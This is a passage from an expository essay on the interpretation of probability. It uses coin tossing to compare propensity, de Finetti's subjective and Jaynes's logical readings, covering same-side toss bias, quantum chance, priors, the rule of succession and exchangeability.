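Imagine an arrow sticking straight up from the coin before the toss. In a perfect flip, the arrow is at right angles to the angular momentum and points upwards for half of each turn. If the tosser's thumb tilts the angular momentum by an angle d from this perfect arrangement, the arrow sweeps out a cone instead. As Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains, the tip of the arrow then moves around a circle that is usually shifted towards the starting side. When the arrow has gone through an angle a around this circle, its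 upward component is

sin²d + cos²d × cos a.

The first term is never negative, and it keeps the arrow pointing upwards for more than half of each turn. The exact fraction is

1/2 + arcsin(tan²d)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. If the coin turns many times and the spin varies smoothly, the coin is about equally likely to be at any stage of a turn when the tosser catches it. The fraction is then also the probability that the coin lands on the side it started on.

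A tilt of 5 degrees gives a probability of 0.502, 10 degrees gives 0.510 and 30 degrees gives 0.608. At 45 degrees or more, the coin never turns over, although it may look as if it does. Diaconis and his colleagues measured the wobble in high-speed film of 27 tosses and used it to predict a probability of about 0.51 for ordinary tosses. Diaconis told Science News that nobody can toss a coin fairly, however vigorous the throw.

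### Testing the prediction with 350,757 flips

Testing such a small bias takes many tosses. With 10,000 tosses, the standard error of the proportion is 0.005, half the predicted effect. In *Are Coins Fair?*, Su estimates that telling 51% from 50% with any confidence would take about 250,000 trials.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) reported 350,757 coin tosses in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*. Forty-eight people tossed 44 kinds of coin, usually in runs of 100, and caught them in the hand. They chose the starting side for the first toss of a run at random or by a fixed rule, then began each later toss with the side that had just landed up. They filmed themselves to guard against errors and fabrication.

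The coins landed on the side they started on 178,079 times, a proportion of 0.508, with a 95% credible interval from 0.506 to 0.509. A model that allows for differences between people and between coins gives an estimate of 0.510. The data favoured models with this same-side bias over models without it by a factor of 2,359. The coins landed heads 175,421 times, or 50.0%, so there was no sign of a bias towards heads or tails.

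The bias varied widely from person to person, with the proportion of tosses landing on the starting side ranging from 0.487 to 0.601. The highest proportion came from someone who tossed 2,800 times. After excluding the four people above 0.53, Bartoš and colleagues found an overall proportion of 0.506. They estimated that the bias was larger at the start, when the proportion was about 0.515, and that some 10,000 tosses might almost eliminate it. Practice may have reduced the wobble, but they could not rule out tiredness or wandering attention as explanations. The participants knew the hypothesis, so some could have influenced the results. In an informal replication by another researcher, 820 people tossed a coin ten times each, and 50.9% of the tosses landed on the starting side.

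In an experiment by Bartoš and colleagues, the tosser mattered more than the coin. They estimated a standard deviation of 0.016 between people in the probability of landing on the starting side, but only 0.002 between coins in the probability of heads.

The same coin can therefore have several values of p. In this experiment, the average probability of heads is about 0.508 if the coin starts heads up, about 0.492 if it starts tails up, and 0.5 if the tosser picks the starting side at random. None of these values belongs to the coin more than the others. A propensity theorist can treat them as propensities of different arrangements. De Finetti could say that Ann should not treat tosses with different starting sides as exchangeable if she knows which side was up. On Jaynes's reading, she can have hypotheses about how much a particular person's tosses wobble.

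### Does the mechanics produce a chance?

If speed and spin fix the result of a toss, the chance of heads on that toss seems to be either 0 or 1. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) describes this as a general problem for objective probabilities in a deterministic world. The philosopher Barry Loewer's solution extends Lewis's theory of chance. The best system, or best summary of the world's history, might include a simple probability distribution over the world's possible starting states, because this would give us a great deal of information about what happens later. The best system could then include chances between 0 and 1 even if its other laws were deterministic.

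*Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (2024) names Michael Strevens, Jacob Rosenthal, Marshall Abrams and Carl Hoefer among the philosophers who think the method of arbitrary functions gives objective probability a physical foundation. For Strevens, the important physical fact is that about half of any small range of fast spins leads to heads. That proportion doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and it would help explain why different people get similar frequencies when they toss coins.

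Wayne Myrvold thinks the physics only constrains what rational people should agree to believe. Suppose Ann expects an average spin of 38 revolutions per second, Ben expects 39, and both allow for a standard deviation of 2. Their probabilities for heads still differ by less than one in a hundred million. According to *Poincaré's Odds*, Laplace had observed as early as the 1780s that the initial distribution often ceases to matter after repeated use of Bayes's method, but Ann and Ben agree this closely before anyone has tossed the coin.

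De Finetti could accept this explanation of why people agree, since it requires only that Ann and Ben have smooth opinions about the spin. To get a chance that does not depend on opinions, we must specify the spread of spins. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) identifies two problems here, justifying the shape of the spread and doing so without relying on further probabilities.

Smoothness alone can't solve them, because it depends on how we measure the starting conditions. Someone could measure spin on a distorted scale on which each range leading to heads is nine times as long as each range leading to tails. A spread that is even on that scale would make the probability of heads 0.9. The scale is absurd because nothing in the way people move their thumbs favours the ranges that lead to heads, but we cannot derive that fact about thumbs from the mechanics of the flight.

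The spread could instead be the actual frequency of different spins. This works fairly well for a million tosses, but if someone tosses a coin three times and then melts it down, there are only three spins, which do not form a smooth curve. We would have to use the frequency that many more tosses would have produced, as in a long-run propensity theory.

Jaynes argued that looking for the physical probability leads to an endless regress. Once we understand how a toss works, the probability of heads becomes the probability of the starting conditions that lead to heads. Those conditions have earlier causes, and once we understand these, we need the probability of those causes in turn. The method of arbitrary functions makes the regress less damaging, because at each step we need to know only that the probability distribution is smooth, not its exact shape. It does not end the regress, because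 the smoothness still needs an explanation.

Jaynes applied the same idea to medicine, where the varying conditions are the patients' states of health. If a treatment cures 60% of patients, that number describes both the treatment and the people who receive it. If the population's diet changes, the cure rate may change even though the treatment is the same. "The treatment has a 60% chance of success" is incomplete in the same way as "the coin has a probability of heads of 0.5".

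### Quantum events

The regress would end if some events had no further cause. Radioactive decay is a good candidate. In standard quantum mechanics, two atoms in exactly the same state can decay at different times, and nothing in the theory explains the difference. For such an event, p could be a chance that does not depend on unknown starting conditions.

Jaynes rejected this interpretation. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), he said that quantum theory had always seemed to have "more the character of a religion than a science". In the chapter on random experiments, he complained that when a condition produces an effect only some of the time, biologists look for another cause, while quantum physicists declare that there isn't one.

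Jaynes imagined people living under permanent clouds who never discover Newton's mechanics because they cannot see the planets. They toss coins, find that heads and tails come up equally often, and take this to be a fundamental law. Every experiment they can do by hand supports this, but then someone builds a machine that controls the launch precisely enough to determine the result. Jaynes expected physicists to find the hidden causes of atomic events in much the same way.

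A theorem that the physicist John Bell proved in 1964 limits what those causes could be. A later version takes the form of a game. Two people in distant laboratories each receive one particle from a pair. Each picks one of two measurements at random and gets a result of either plus or minus. They win if their results match, except when both pick the second measurement, in which case the results must differ.

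Suppose each particle leaves the source with a fixed result for each measurement, and nothing done in one laboratory can affect the other. Call the first player's two results A1 and A2 and the second player's B1 and B2. To win every time, the players would need A1 = B1, A1 = B2, A2 = B1 and A2 ≠ B2. The first three conditions make all four results the same, which contradicts the last. At most three of the four combinations can win, so the players can win at most 75% of the time on average. With suitably prepared particles, quantum mechanics allows them to win 85.4% of the time, and experiments have beaten the 75% limit.

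Jaynes (1989) objected that Bell had confused logical dependence with physical influence. Whether or not this objection works against versions of the theorem that use conditional probabilities, it does not affect the game, where the argument only requires counting the possible combinations of fixed results. The argument therefore rules out hidden causes like a coin's speed and spin, if these are set at the source, unaffected by the distant laboratory and unrelated to the players' choices.

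Determinism is compatible with Bell's theorem. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions and move by deterministic laws, but a measurement in one place can immediately affect a particle far away. Bohmian mechanics also needs a particular distribution of starting positions to give the usual quantum probabilities, as *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* points out. This raises the same problem as the spread of a coin's spins. Determinism also survives if the particles and the players' choices were coordinated in advance, but then the players could not choose measurements independently of what they were measuring.

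Some other theories put chance directly into the laws. In one that GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed in 1986, each particle has a tiny probability per second of suddenly "collapsing" to a fairly definite position. At their suggested rate of about 10^−16 per second, a single particle would typically go hundreds of millions of years without collapsing. An object with 10^23 particles would undergo about ten million collapses a second, which would explain why we never see a coin in two places at once. If a law like this is true, a propensity theorist can say that p refers to a number in the law. Such theories make slightly different predictions from standard quantum mechanics, so experiments can test them.

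None of this would make an ordinary coin toss fundamentally chancy in the same way. Even if quantum events in the tosser's nerves affected the spin, the stripes are so narrow that the exact probabilities of those events would make almost no difference to how often the coin lands heads, as with the details of any other smooth spread.

### Unknown quantum states

Physicists often talk of estimating an "unknown quantum state". A quantum state gives the probability of each result of every possible measurement, so anyone who thinks these probabilities are degrees of belief faces de Finetti's puzzle about unknown probabilities. Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack proved their quantum version of de Finetti's theorem to solve this puzzle.

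In the quantum version, particles replace tosses, and an unknown state, the same for every particle, replaces p. Describing the state of an electron's spin takes three numbers rather than one, such as the probabilities of "up" for measurements in three perpendicular directions.

Suppose a source prepares all its electrons the same way, either with spin up along the vertical or with spin right along the horizontal, and Ann considers the two preparations equally plausible. An electron prepared with spin up always gives "up" in a vertical measurement and gives "right" half the time in a horizontal one. An electron prepared with spin right always gives "right" in a horizontal measurement and gives "up" half the time in a vertical one. Ann's probability for "up" in a vertical measurement is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and so is her probability for "right" in a horizontal measurement.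 If the first electron gives "up" in a vertical measurement, the vertical preparation becomes twice as plausible as the horizontal one. This result changes her probabilities for both measurements on the next electron, raising "up" in a vertical measurement to 5/6 and lowering "right" in a horizontal one to 2/3.

The theorem again requires a sequence that could continue indefinitely. Physicists can prepare two electrons whose spins always differ when measured in the same direction. No prior over a shared state fits such a pair, just as no prior over p fits the two-ball urn.

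DeBrota and Love use the theorem to model people who learn from quantum experiments. In one of their simulations, an agent receives a series of particles, measures each in one of three ways picked at random, and gradually forms an estimate of the state. The agent doesn't need to believe that the particles have objective chances.

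## What each reading says happens when data arrive

After seven heads in ten tosses, Ann's uniform prior gives heads on toss eleven a probability of two thirds. She can get this figure without mentioning p, by taking the probability of the sequence she saw followed by a head and dividing it by the probability of the sequence alone.

A propensity theorist gets these two probabilities by averaging over chances, de Finetti gets them from Ann's opinions about sequences, and Jaynes gets them by averaging over hypotheses about the setup. From the same two probabilities, all three must get two thirds. If they start with the same probabilities for sequences, they will go on agreeing however the coin lands, so no series of results can count in favour of one reading.

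They disagree about what Ann has learned. A propensity theorist says she has learned about a physical quantity, the coin's chance of heads. She is now 89% sure that this chance exceeds one half, and that would be worth knowing even if nobody tossed the coin again.

De Finetti thought that the results affect only Ann's opinions about further results. In lectures in 1979, he even denied that using Bayes's theorem changes a person's opinion. A person who says "It is Wednesday" one day and "It is Thursday" the next has not changed her mind. Likewise, Ann already thought that heads would have a probability of two thirds on the next toss if seven of the first ten landed heads, and she is now applying that opinion.

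If p labels hypotheses about the setup, Ann has also learned something about those hypotheses. If she saw a single tail, for example, she would know that Algernon is not tossing his two-headed coin.

### A new tossing machine

Suppose a machine made the ten tosses, and Ann learns that an engineer replaced it before the eleventh. She arrived at two thirds by assuming that nothing would change, so she has to reconsider that figure.

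For a follower of Popper, the propensity belongs to the whole arrangement, so the new machine may change the chance of heads. Ann needs an opinion about how the old and new chances are related. If the coin alone determines the chance, the two are equal and she should still say 2/3. If the chances are unrelated and she has a uniform prior over the new one, she should say 1/2. If she thinks these two possibilities are equally probable, she should say 7/12, or 0.583. The first ten tosses cannot help her choose between them, because those tosses have the same probability under both. A head on toss eleven would raise her probability that only the coin matters from 0.5 to 0.571.

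De Finetti would say that Ann no longer considers toss eleven exchangeable with the others. His theorem then does not determine how the first ten results bear on it, and coherence allows her any answer. In a footnote to "Foresight" that Porta Mana and colleagues quote, he wrote that he saw no reason in principle why someone could not give each trial "different and absolutely arbitrary probabilities".

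On Jaynes's reading, Ann should ask which of her hypotheses still apply after the machine is replaced. Suppose she began with the three in the table and, for simplicity, ruled out the possibility that the coin was bent and the machine was also badly adjusted. She trusts the engineer to adjust the new machine properly.

| Hypothesis | Plausibility before the tosses | Plausibility after seven heads in ten | Plausibility of heads, old machine | Plausibility of heads, new machine |
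|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight coin, well-adjusted machine | 0.5 | 0.305 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bent coin | 0.25 | 0.347 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Badly adjusted machine | 0.25 | 0.347 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Ann gives heads on toss eleven a plausibility of 0.569 with the new machine, whereas she would have given it 0.639 with the old one. The label "p is 0.7" covered both the bent coin and the badly adjusted machine, because they gave heads the same plausibility on the first ten tosses. Now that the machine has been replaced, they give heads different plausibilities. If Ann had remembered only her distribution over p, she could not work out the new plausibility.

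The replacement itself may also be evidence. If engineers are three times as likely to replace a badly adjusted machine as a good one, the plausibility of a bent coin falls to 0.205 and that of heads to 0.541.

A propensity theorist could use the same table and call the last two columns chances. De Finetti could let Ann bet on the coin's shape and the machine's adjustment. Both would then get the same answers. If Ann calls p a propensity of the arrangement, she knows that the replacement may matter, but not how much. She can work out how much from the hypotheses, but only because she has already decided what a new machine would do with a straight coin and with a bent one.

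### The poorly informed robot

In chapter 9 of *Probability Theory*, Jaynes's imaginary robot knows only how many times an experiment will be repeated and which results are possible each time. With two possible results and n trials, it has no reason to prefer any of the 2^n sequences, so it gives each a probability of 1/2^n. *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates* points out that the robot will then give each result a probability of 1/2 on the next trial, however many results it has seen. After 100 heads in a row, its probability for another is 1/2^101 divided by 1/2^100, which is 1/2.

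The robot's opinions are exchangeable, and the mixing distribution puts all its weight on p = 1/2. On the chance reading, these are the opinions of someone certain that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent. For Jaynes, they describe a robot that has no information connecting one toss with another. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), Jaynes defended the general principle that someone with no information about correlations between trials should not assume any.

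The same formula expresses both states of mind for bets on the tosses alone, but the two differ when other information arrives. Suppose a reliable witness says that every toss used the same bent coin, without saying which way it was bent. Someone who was certain that the coin was fair would have to reject the report or give up a certainty that Bayes's theorem cannot revise. The robot would have a new problem to solve, and if it adopted a uniform prior over p, its probability for another head after 100 heads would be 101/102.

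But the robot's ignorance differs from an open-minded person's. Suppose Ann assigns a probability of one in a million to the tosses sharing an unknown p, with a uniform prior over its values, and otherwise agrees with the robot. After 30 heads in a row, she will give another head a probability of 0.956. The robot stays at 1/2 because it gives no weight to any connection between tosses, so it predicts as if someone had proved that there is none. Jaynes can call this ignorance in a robot that has not considered any connection, but a person who thinks one is even slightly possible needs a different formula.

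### Why people with different priors come to agree

Unlike the robot, most people with exchangeable opinions move towards the observed frequency. The table shows the probability of heads on the next toss for four priors if 70% of the tosses so far have landed heads.

| Prior | 10 tosses | 100 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 10,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
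| Beta(10, 10) | 0.567 | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
| Beta(1000, 1000) | 0.501 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.667 |
| All weight on p = 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Agreement comes from the factor p^k(1−p)^(n−k), which is the same for everybody. Let f be the observed frequency of heads. The results favour p = f over any other value by a factor of e^(nD), where

D = f ln(f/p) + (1−f) ln[(1−f)/(1−p)].

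D is the relative entropy between f and p. Polson and Zantedeschi explain in *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) that this kind of quantity governs how the posterior concentrates in large samples. If 70% of the tosses are heads, the results favour 0.7 over 0.5 by 2.3 to one after ten tosses, about 3,700 to one after 100, and about 5 × 10^35 to one after 1,000. Values of p far from 0.7 soon have almost no weight. Any smooth prior is nearly flat over the narrow range that remains, so its shape hardly matters.

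Data cannot correct a prior that excludes the right region, because multiplying zero by any factor leaves zero. Suppose Ben's prior is uniform from 0 to 0.6 and zero above that. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, he gives the next head a probability of 0.598, and however many more heads he sees, that probability will never exceed 0.6. The width of a posterior doesn't show whether the prior excluded the right region. Ben's posterior is about one-sixth as wide as Ann's, so he looks surer than she is.

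Porta Mana and colleagues note that in such cases the distribution concentrates on the nearest values that the prior allows, and that "nearest" needs to be defined more exactly. With two possible results, it can be defined by relative entropy, which can rank values differently from ordinary distance. Suppose 90 of 100 tosses land heads and the prior allows only p = 0.8 and p = 0.99. The observed 0.9 is slightly closer to 0.99, but the results favour 0.8 by about 48,000 to one, because ten tails are extremely improbable if p is 0.99.

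For their views to converge, people also have to interpret the evidence in the same way. In chapter 5 of *Probability Theory*, Jaynes discusses how the same information can make views diverge. Suppose Ann and Ben both think there is a probability of 1/2 that a coin favours heads, and its owner tells them that it does. If Ann thinks the owner tells the truth 90% of the time and Ben thinks 20%, her probability rises to 0.9 and his falls to 0.2. Their probabilities would move closer together if they watched the tosses themselves.

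A propensity theorist can say that people's estimates converge on the truth as well as on one another. If the coin has a constant chance of 0.7 and the tosses are independent, then with chance 1 the frequency will approach 0.7, and so will the estimate of everyone whose prior did not exclude values near it. De Finetti recognizes no true chance, so he can say only that the estimates will come to agree with one another and with the observed frequency. On Jaynes's reading, people become confident in whichever group of hypotheses best fits the frequency, although there may be a better explanation that nobody has thought of.

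None of this guarantees that the proportion of heads will settle down. If the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before, the proportion will swing between about one third and two thirds forever. After 1,023 tosses, 341 of them heads, the uniform prior gives another head a probability of 0.334 and Beta(10, 10) gives it 0.337. Although the two observers agree almost perfectly at this point, the next 1,024 tosses all land heads.

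Wagenmakers and colleagues write that de Finetti's theorem offers a solution to David Hume's problem of induction, the question of why the future should resemble the past. The theorem explains why someone with exchangeable opinions and a sufficiently open prior will expect this resemblance. But her expectation follows from her opinions, and the coin's future tosses may not match it.

### Where the prior comes from

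De Finetti allowed Ann any prior that keeps her bets coherent. Two people with the same information may choose different priors, and he would not say that either had made a mistake. This does not force them to choose blindly. The philosopher W. E. Johnson showed in the 1920s how a simple judgement about predictions can narrow the choice when there are at least three possible results. As Wagenmakers and colleagues explain, he assumed that the trials are exchangeable, that every finite sequence is possible, and that the probability of a result depends only on how often it has occurred and on the number of trials. Either past results then never matter, as for the poorly informed robot, or the predictive probability of result j is

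(n_j + k_j)/(n + k),

where n_j is the number of times it has occurred, each k_j is a fixed positive number, and k is their total. Ann still has to choose the k_j.

Jaynes found that much freedom unacceptable in science. He held that two people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities, and that personal probability belongs to psychology and has no place in applied statistics. He respected an engineer's judgement about a machine's reliability if it came from calculations of stress and wear, but he thought a statistician should use those facts directly instead of the engineer's opinion.

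Jaynes's method starts with "testable" information, which any proposed prior either clearly agrees with or clearly contradicts. The fact that someone was pleased by the suggestion that a parameter is large would not qualify. Suppose Ann knows that heads and tails are both possible and that coins from a certain factory have averaged 60% heads. If she starts from the uniform density, the maximum-entropy prior with a mean of 0.6 is proportional to e^(1.23p), which is 3.4 times as high at p = 1 as at p = 0. After seven heads in ten tosses, this prior gives the next head a probability of 0.687. De Finetti would allow this prior, but also Beta(6, 4), which gives 0.65, and Beta(600, 400), which gives 0.601.

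The calculation needs a starting point that represents ignorance, and for an unknown success rate Jaynes did not choose the uniform density. He imagined a large population whose members have read conflicting newspapers and so give success different probabilities. They then all receive one further piece of evidence. By Bayes's theorem, each person multiplies their odds on success, p/(1−p), by the same factor. Jaynes argued that if the population is in total confusion, the evidence should leave the overall spread of opinion unchanged, with as many people in any given range as before. Multiplying the odds by a factor adds a constant to their logarithm, so the spread must be even over the logarithm of the odds. Converted back to p, this gives a density proportional to

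1/[p(1−p)].

Statisticians usually call this Haldane's prior, which is confusing because Haldane's prior for universal laws is a different one that puts half its weight on the hypothesis that every trial succeeds. "Log-odds prior" is a clearer name.

The log-odds prior has an infinite area under it, so it is not an ordinary probability distribution. After at least one success and one failure, however, the posterior is an ordinary beta distribution, and the predictive probability equals the observed frequency, which is 0.7 for seven heads in ten tosses. After exactly one success and one failure, the posterior is uniform. Jaynes concluded that the uniform prior suits someone who knows that both results are possible, and the log-odds prior suits someone who doesn't know whether they both are.

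His example is a chemist who finds an unlabelled jar and has no idea whether the compound in it dissolves in water. One sample dissolves, and the chemist confidently infers that the rest will too. The uniform prior gives the next sample only a 2/3 probability of dissolving. The log-odds prior, after that first sample, puts overwhelming weight near p = 1. Beta(0.01, 0.01), a similar prior with finite area, gives the next sample a 0.990 probability of dissolving.

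Jaynes's chemist is reasonably confident because he knows that samples of the same compound usually behave alike. Without that knowledge, one sample would not justify the inference. A traveller who sees one person wearing a hat in an unfamiliar country should not become 99% confident that the next person will be wearing one. Richard Price thought that a first experiment on a new kind of object would show only what can happen and give no reason to expect it again.

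The derivation also brings back the puzzle about what p stands for. Jaynes admitted that the prior looked like "a probability of a probability" and avoided this by making p the belief of one member of a crowd. He then merged the crowd into the mind of a single statistician. The prior's symmetry suits people's opinions, because evidence can change the odds they give to heads. But evidence doesn't change a coin's shape, so if p labels hypotheses about that shape, it isn't clear why the prior should have this symmetry.

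Someone can accept Jaynes's reading of p without accepting his search for a uniquely correct prior. Porta Mana and colleagues treat initial plausibilities as conventions, which puts them closer to de Finetti than to Jaynes on priors.

Wagenmakers and colleagues note that someone who treats the parameter as physical, as a propensity theorist does, can treat the prior as either physical or subjective. Bayes's table has a physical prior, since the first ball could stop anywhere with equal chance. So does a coin picked at random from a box in which a third of the coins have a 0.4 chance of heads and the rest have a 0.7 chance. If nobody knows of any such process, the propensity theorist has to use a degree of belief as the prior, chosen in de Finetti's way or in Jaynes's. The Principal Principle connects chances with the probabilities of results, but it does not determine the prior probability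 of each chance.

Many statisticians who believe in physical chances avoid priors. They might report a 90% confidence interval, using a method whose intervals contain the true value in about 90% of repeated experiments. Jaynes found that intervals from the log-odds prior are nearly the same in practice. For 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, his 90% interval runs from 0.676 to 0.724. With that much data, a propensity theorist who rejects priors and a Bayesian who follows Jaynes can report the same numbers but disagree about what they mean.

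### Objections to the rule of succession

The most common objection to the rule of succession is that it makes universal laws too improbable to believe. The nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, considered a law that had held in all 100 instances examined, with 1,000 still to check. The uniform prior gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against all the rest fitting. De Morgan conceded that this was "at variance with all our notions", but thought that those notions also come from long experience of nature's regularity, which makes even the first instance of a new law impressive.

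Haldane's prior for universal laws builds in some of that experience. According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, it gives the law itself a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) after n successes, which Laplace's rule gives only to the next success. The probability that the next trial fails is 1/(n+2) under Laplace's rule and 1/(n+2)² under Haldane's prior, or 1/12 and 1/144 after ten successes. In De Morgan's example, Haldane's prior raises the probability that the remaining 1,000 instances all fit from 0.092 to 0.991.

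The extra weight at p = 1 represents different things on different readings. If p is a limiting frequency, Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that p = 1 allows a few early failures, or even infinitely many failures if they become rare enough. A sequence that fails only on prime-numbered trials, for example, has a limiting frequency of 1. If p = 1 stands for "the coin has two heads", a single tail refutes it. On the chance reading, a failure would have a chance of zero, which is not quite the same as being impossible when there are infinitely many trials. De Finetti can avoid the question by asking Ann about the next thousand or million trials.

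Another objection is that the answer depends on how we divide up the possible results. If seven of ten draws from an urn are red and we distinguish only red from other colours, the rule gives another red a probability of 8/12, or 0.667. In chapter 18 of *Probability Theory*, Jaynes generalises the rule to K possible results as (n_j + 1)/(n + K), which gives 8/13, or 0.615, if we distinguish red, blue and green. He can reply that knowing there are exactly three colours is different information from knowing only that a ball may or may not be red. This is fair if Ann has that information, but merely learning two names for "not red" should not change her mind about red.

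Jaynes's general answer extends Laplace's caveat about the sunrise. He argues that the rule is correct for the information it assumes, but critics apply it to cases where they know more, then blame it for ignoring information they left out of the calculation. This answers the ridicule, but it also means that the rule applies unchanged in few cases. It requires a p that stays the same throughout, results that are independent once p is known, and no reason to favour any interval of p over another of equal width. Bayes's table example meets all three requirements.

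## When the order of the results matters

Someone whose opinions about the tosses are exchangeable predicts from the numbers of heads and tails alone. If the results follow a pattern, those numbers may leave out the most useful evidence.

### Twenty alternating tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails and so on for 20 tosses. Most people would expect heads next. Ann, who has exchangeable opinions and a uniform mixing distribution, has seen ten heads and ten tails, so she gives heads a probability of 11/22, or one half.

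Her forecasts along the way are less accurate than a constant forecast of one half. Before every even-numbered toss she has seen one more head than tails, so she slightly favours heads, and the coin lands tails. If the penalty on each toss is the square of the probability given to the wrong side, her total is 5.64, compared with 5 for the constant forecast.

Ann can avoid this by taking a rival hypothesis seriously before the first toss. According to the rival, the first toss is equally likely to land either way, and each later toss switches sides with a fixed but unknown probability s. She spreads her opinion about s uniformly from 0 to 1, gives the rival a probability of 1%, and leaves 99% on her original opinion. The probabilities of the alternating record are then

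original opinion: 10! × 10!/21! = 1/3,879,876

rival: 1/2 × ∫ s^19 ds = 1/2 × 1/20 = 1/40.

The record gives a likelihood ratio of about 97,000 to 1 in favour of the rival. Ann began with odds of 99 to 1 against the rival, so her odds are now about 980 to 1 in its favour. Under the rival, the rule of succession applies to switches instead of heads. After 19 switches in 19 opportunities, it gives another switch a probability of 20/21, or about 0.952.

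| Alternating tosses so far | Odds for the rival | Ann's probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 to 1 | 0.538 |
| 10 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.739 |
| 14 | 19 to 1 | 0.911 |
| 20 | 980 to 1 | 0.952 |

At the start, the 1% has little effect. It raises her probability for HTH from 0.0833 to 0.0842 and leaves HHT and THH at 0.0833. But her opinions are no longer exchangeable, so no distribution over a single p can represent them.

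### The game of red or blue

Gillies thinks cases where results depend on one another undermine de Finetti's attempt to do without chances. In *The subjective theory*, a chapter of his *Philosophical Theories of Probability* (2000), he accepts degree of belief as one legitimate meaning of probability but rejects what he calls de Finetti's "exchangeability reduction" of objective probabilities.

His example is a game called red or blue. The player keeps a score and tosses a fair coin at each go, adding 1 for heads and subtracting 1 for tails. The go is blue if the new score is zero or more, and red if it is negative. Choosing a starting score of 0 or −1 by another toss gives the colours equal chances. The colours are not independent, even though the coin tosses are. If the score is 40, for instance, the next 40 goes are certain to be blue.

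Suppose an observer who sees only the colours records 699 blue goes followed by 301 red ones. With exchangeable opinions and a uniform prior, the observer gives a probability of 700/1,002, or about 0.70, that the next go will be blue. Someone who knows the rules but not the score would give a probability of 1/302, or about 0.003, because after so many red goes the score is probably far below zero. More data may not help the observer. In a long game, there is a probability of about 0.41 that one colour will account for at least 90% of the goes, even though each colour has a probability of one half on every go.

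Gillies concludes that exchangeability works only where the trials are objectively independent, so anyone who assumes exchangeability is in effect assuming objective independence. De Finetti would then be relying on the kind of fact he wanted to eliminate. Good objected that people get their exchangeable opinions from a belief in chance. Gillies adds that those opinions lead to bad predictions when the belief is false.

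The mathematics seems to support him for infinite sequences. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025) finds hardly any difference in that case between assuming exchangeability and assuming that the observations are independent and identically distributed, but finds that the difference may be vast for finite sequences, as with the two-ball urn.

Even in an endless sequence, exchangeability requires only that the order of the results doesn't help predict the next one, which is weaker than physical independence. Every draw from a Pólya urn changes the contents for the next draw, yet exchangeable predictions are still exactly right. Gillies is right that this requirement can fail, and that calling it a personal judgement won't protect Ann from losing money when it does.

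### Could Ann have been surprised?

A follower of de Finetti can reply that nobody has to judge the colours exchangeable. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, contrasts de Finetti with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose early work treated exchangeability as a rule of rationality for people with no evidence about order. For de Finetti, exchangeability was a personal judgement that presupposed knowledge of the situation. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, adds that de Finetti expected such judgements to be rigorous and use all the available information. An observer who suspected a running score should therefore not have judged the results exchangeable, and neither should Ann if she suspected switching.

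This is a good reply for suspicions that people have in advance. But suppose Ann had not considered that the results might alternate, and only after 20 alternating tosses wants to give heads a probability of 0.95. Under her original exchangeable opinions, she would have paid 50p for a £1 ticket on heads at toss 21, with the bet called off unless the first 20 tosses alternated. De Finetti denied that using Bayes's theorem changes a person's opinion, but if Ann now pays 95p for that ticket, she has changed hers, and coherence does not determine when she should do so.

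Ann could instead claim that her opinions were only approximately exchangeable all along. De Finetti regarded exact numerical degrees of belief as a useful fiction, and a 1% suspicion of switching would have made almost no difference to her prices for the first few tosses. But a suspicion too small to notice beforehand can determine what she ought to say after 20 tosses. If we infer her earlier suspicions from her later reaction, we can explain any reaction, so we learn very little from the claim that she was coherent throughout.

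The statistician Gelman (2012) doubts that anyone can write down a complete prior. He asks why people who could construct a prior they fully believed wouldn't just look at the data and write down the posterior. If he is right, the prior Ann writes down is a simplification of her opinions, and she may well find it left something out. She can then be surprised, but the theorem describes only the simplified prior, not everything she believed.

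### A table in place of p

De Finetti knew that full exchangeability was often too strong an assumption, and in 1938 he studied weaker versions. Suppose Ann tosses two similar coins. The tosses are partially exchangeable for her if she thinks order is irrelevant among the tosses of each coin but doesn't treat a toss of one as interchangeable with a toss of the other. Each coin then has its own parameter, and the mixing distribution covers pairs of values. If Ann thinks the two values are probably close together, results from the first coin will affect her predictions for the second. Huttegger gives medical trials with men and women as another example, and the old and new tossing machines are a third.

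The same idea works for a single coin if Ann puts the tosses that follow heads in one group and those that follow tails in another. She now needs two numbers, which form a table:

| Last toss | Probability of heads next | Probability of tails next |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | a | 1−a |
| Tails | b | 1−b |

A process that follows a table like this is a Markov chain, in which the next result depends only on the last one. An ordinary coin is the special case where a and b are equal. In Ann's switching hypothesis, a is 1−s and b is s.

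Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, identify the opinions that correspond to an unknown table. Two sequences must have the same probability whenever they start with the same result and contain the same number of each kind of transition, such as heads to tails. HHTHT and HTHHT both start with heads and contain one transition from heads to heads, two from heads to tails and one from tails to heads, so they must be equally probable. HHHTT also has three heads but has different transitions, so its probability may differ. Diaconis and Freedman call this condition partial exchangeability as well, but others use the less confusing name "Markov exchangeability".

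They prove that if the process is certain to keep returning to its starting result, an opinion meets this condition exactly when it is an average of Markov chains. For a sequence that starts with heads, the formula is

probability of the sequence = P(heads first) × the average of a^(HH) (1−a)^(HT) b^(TH) (1−b)^(TT),

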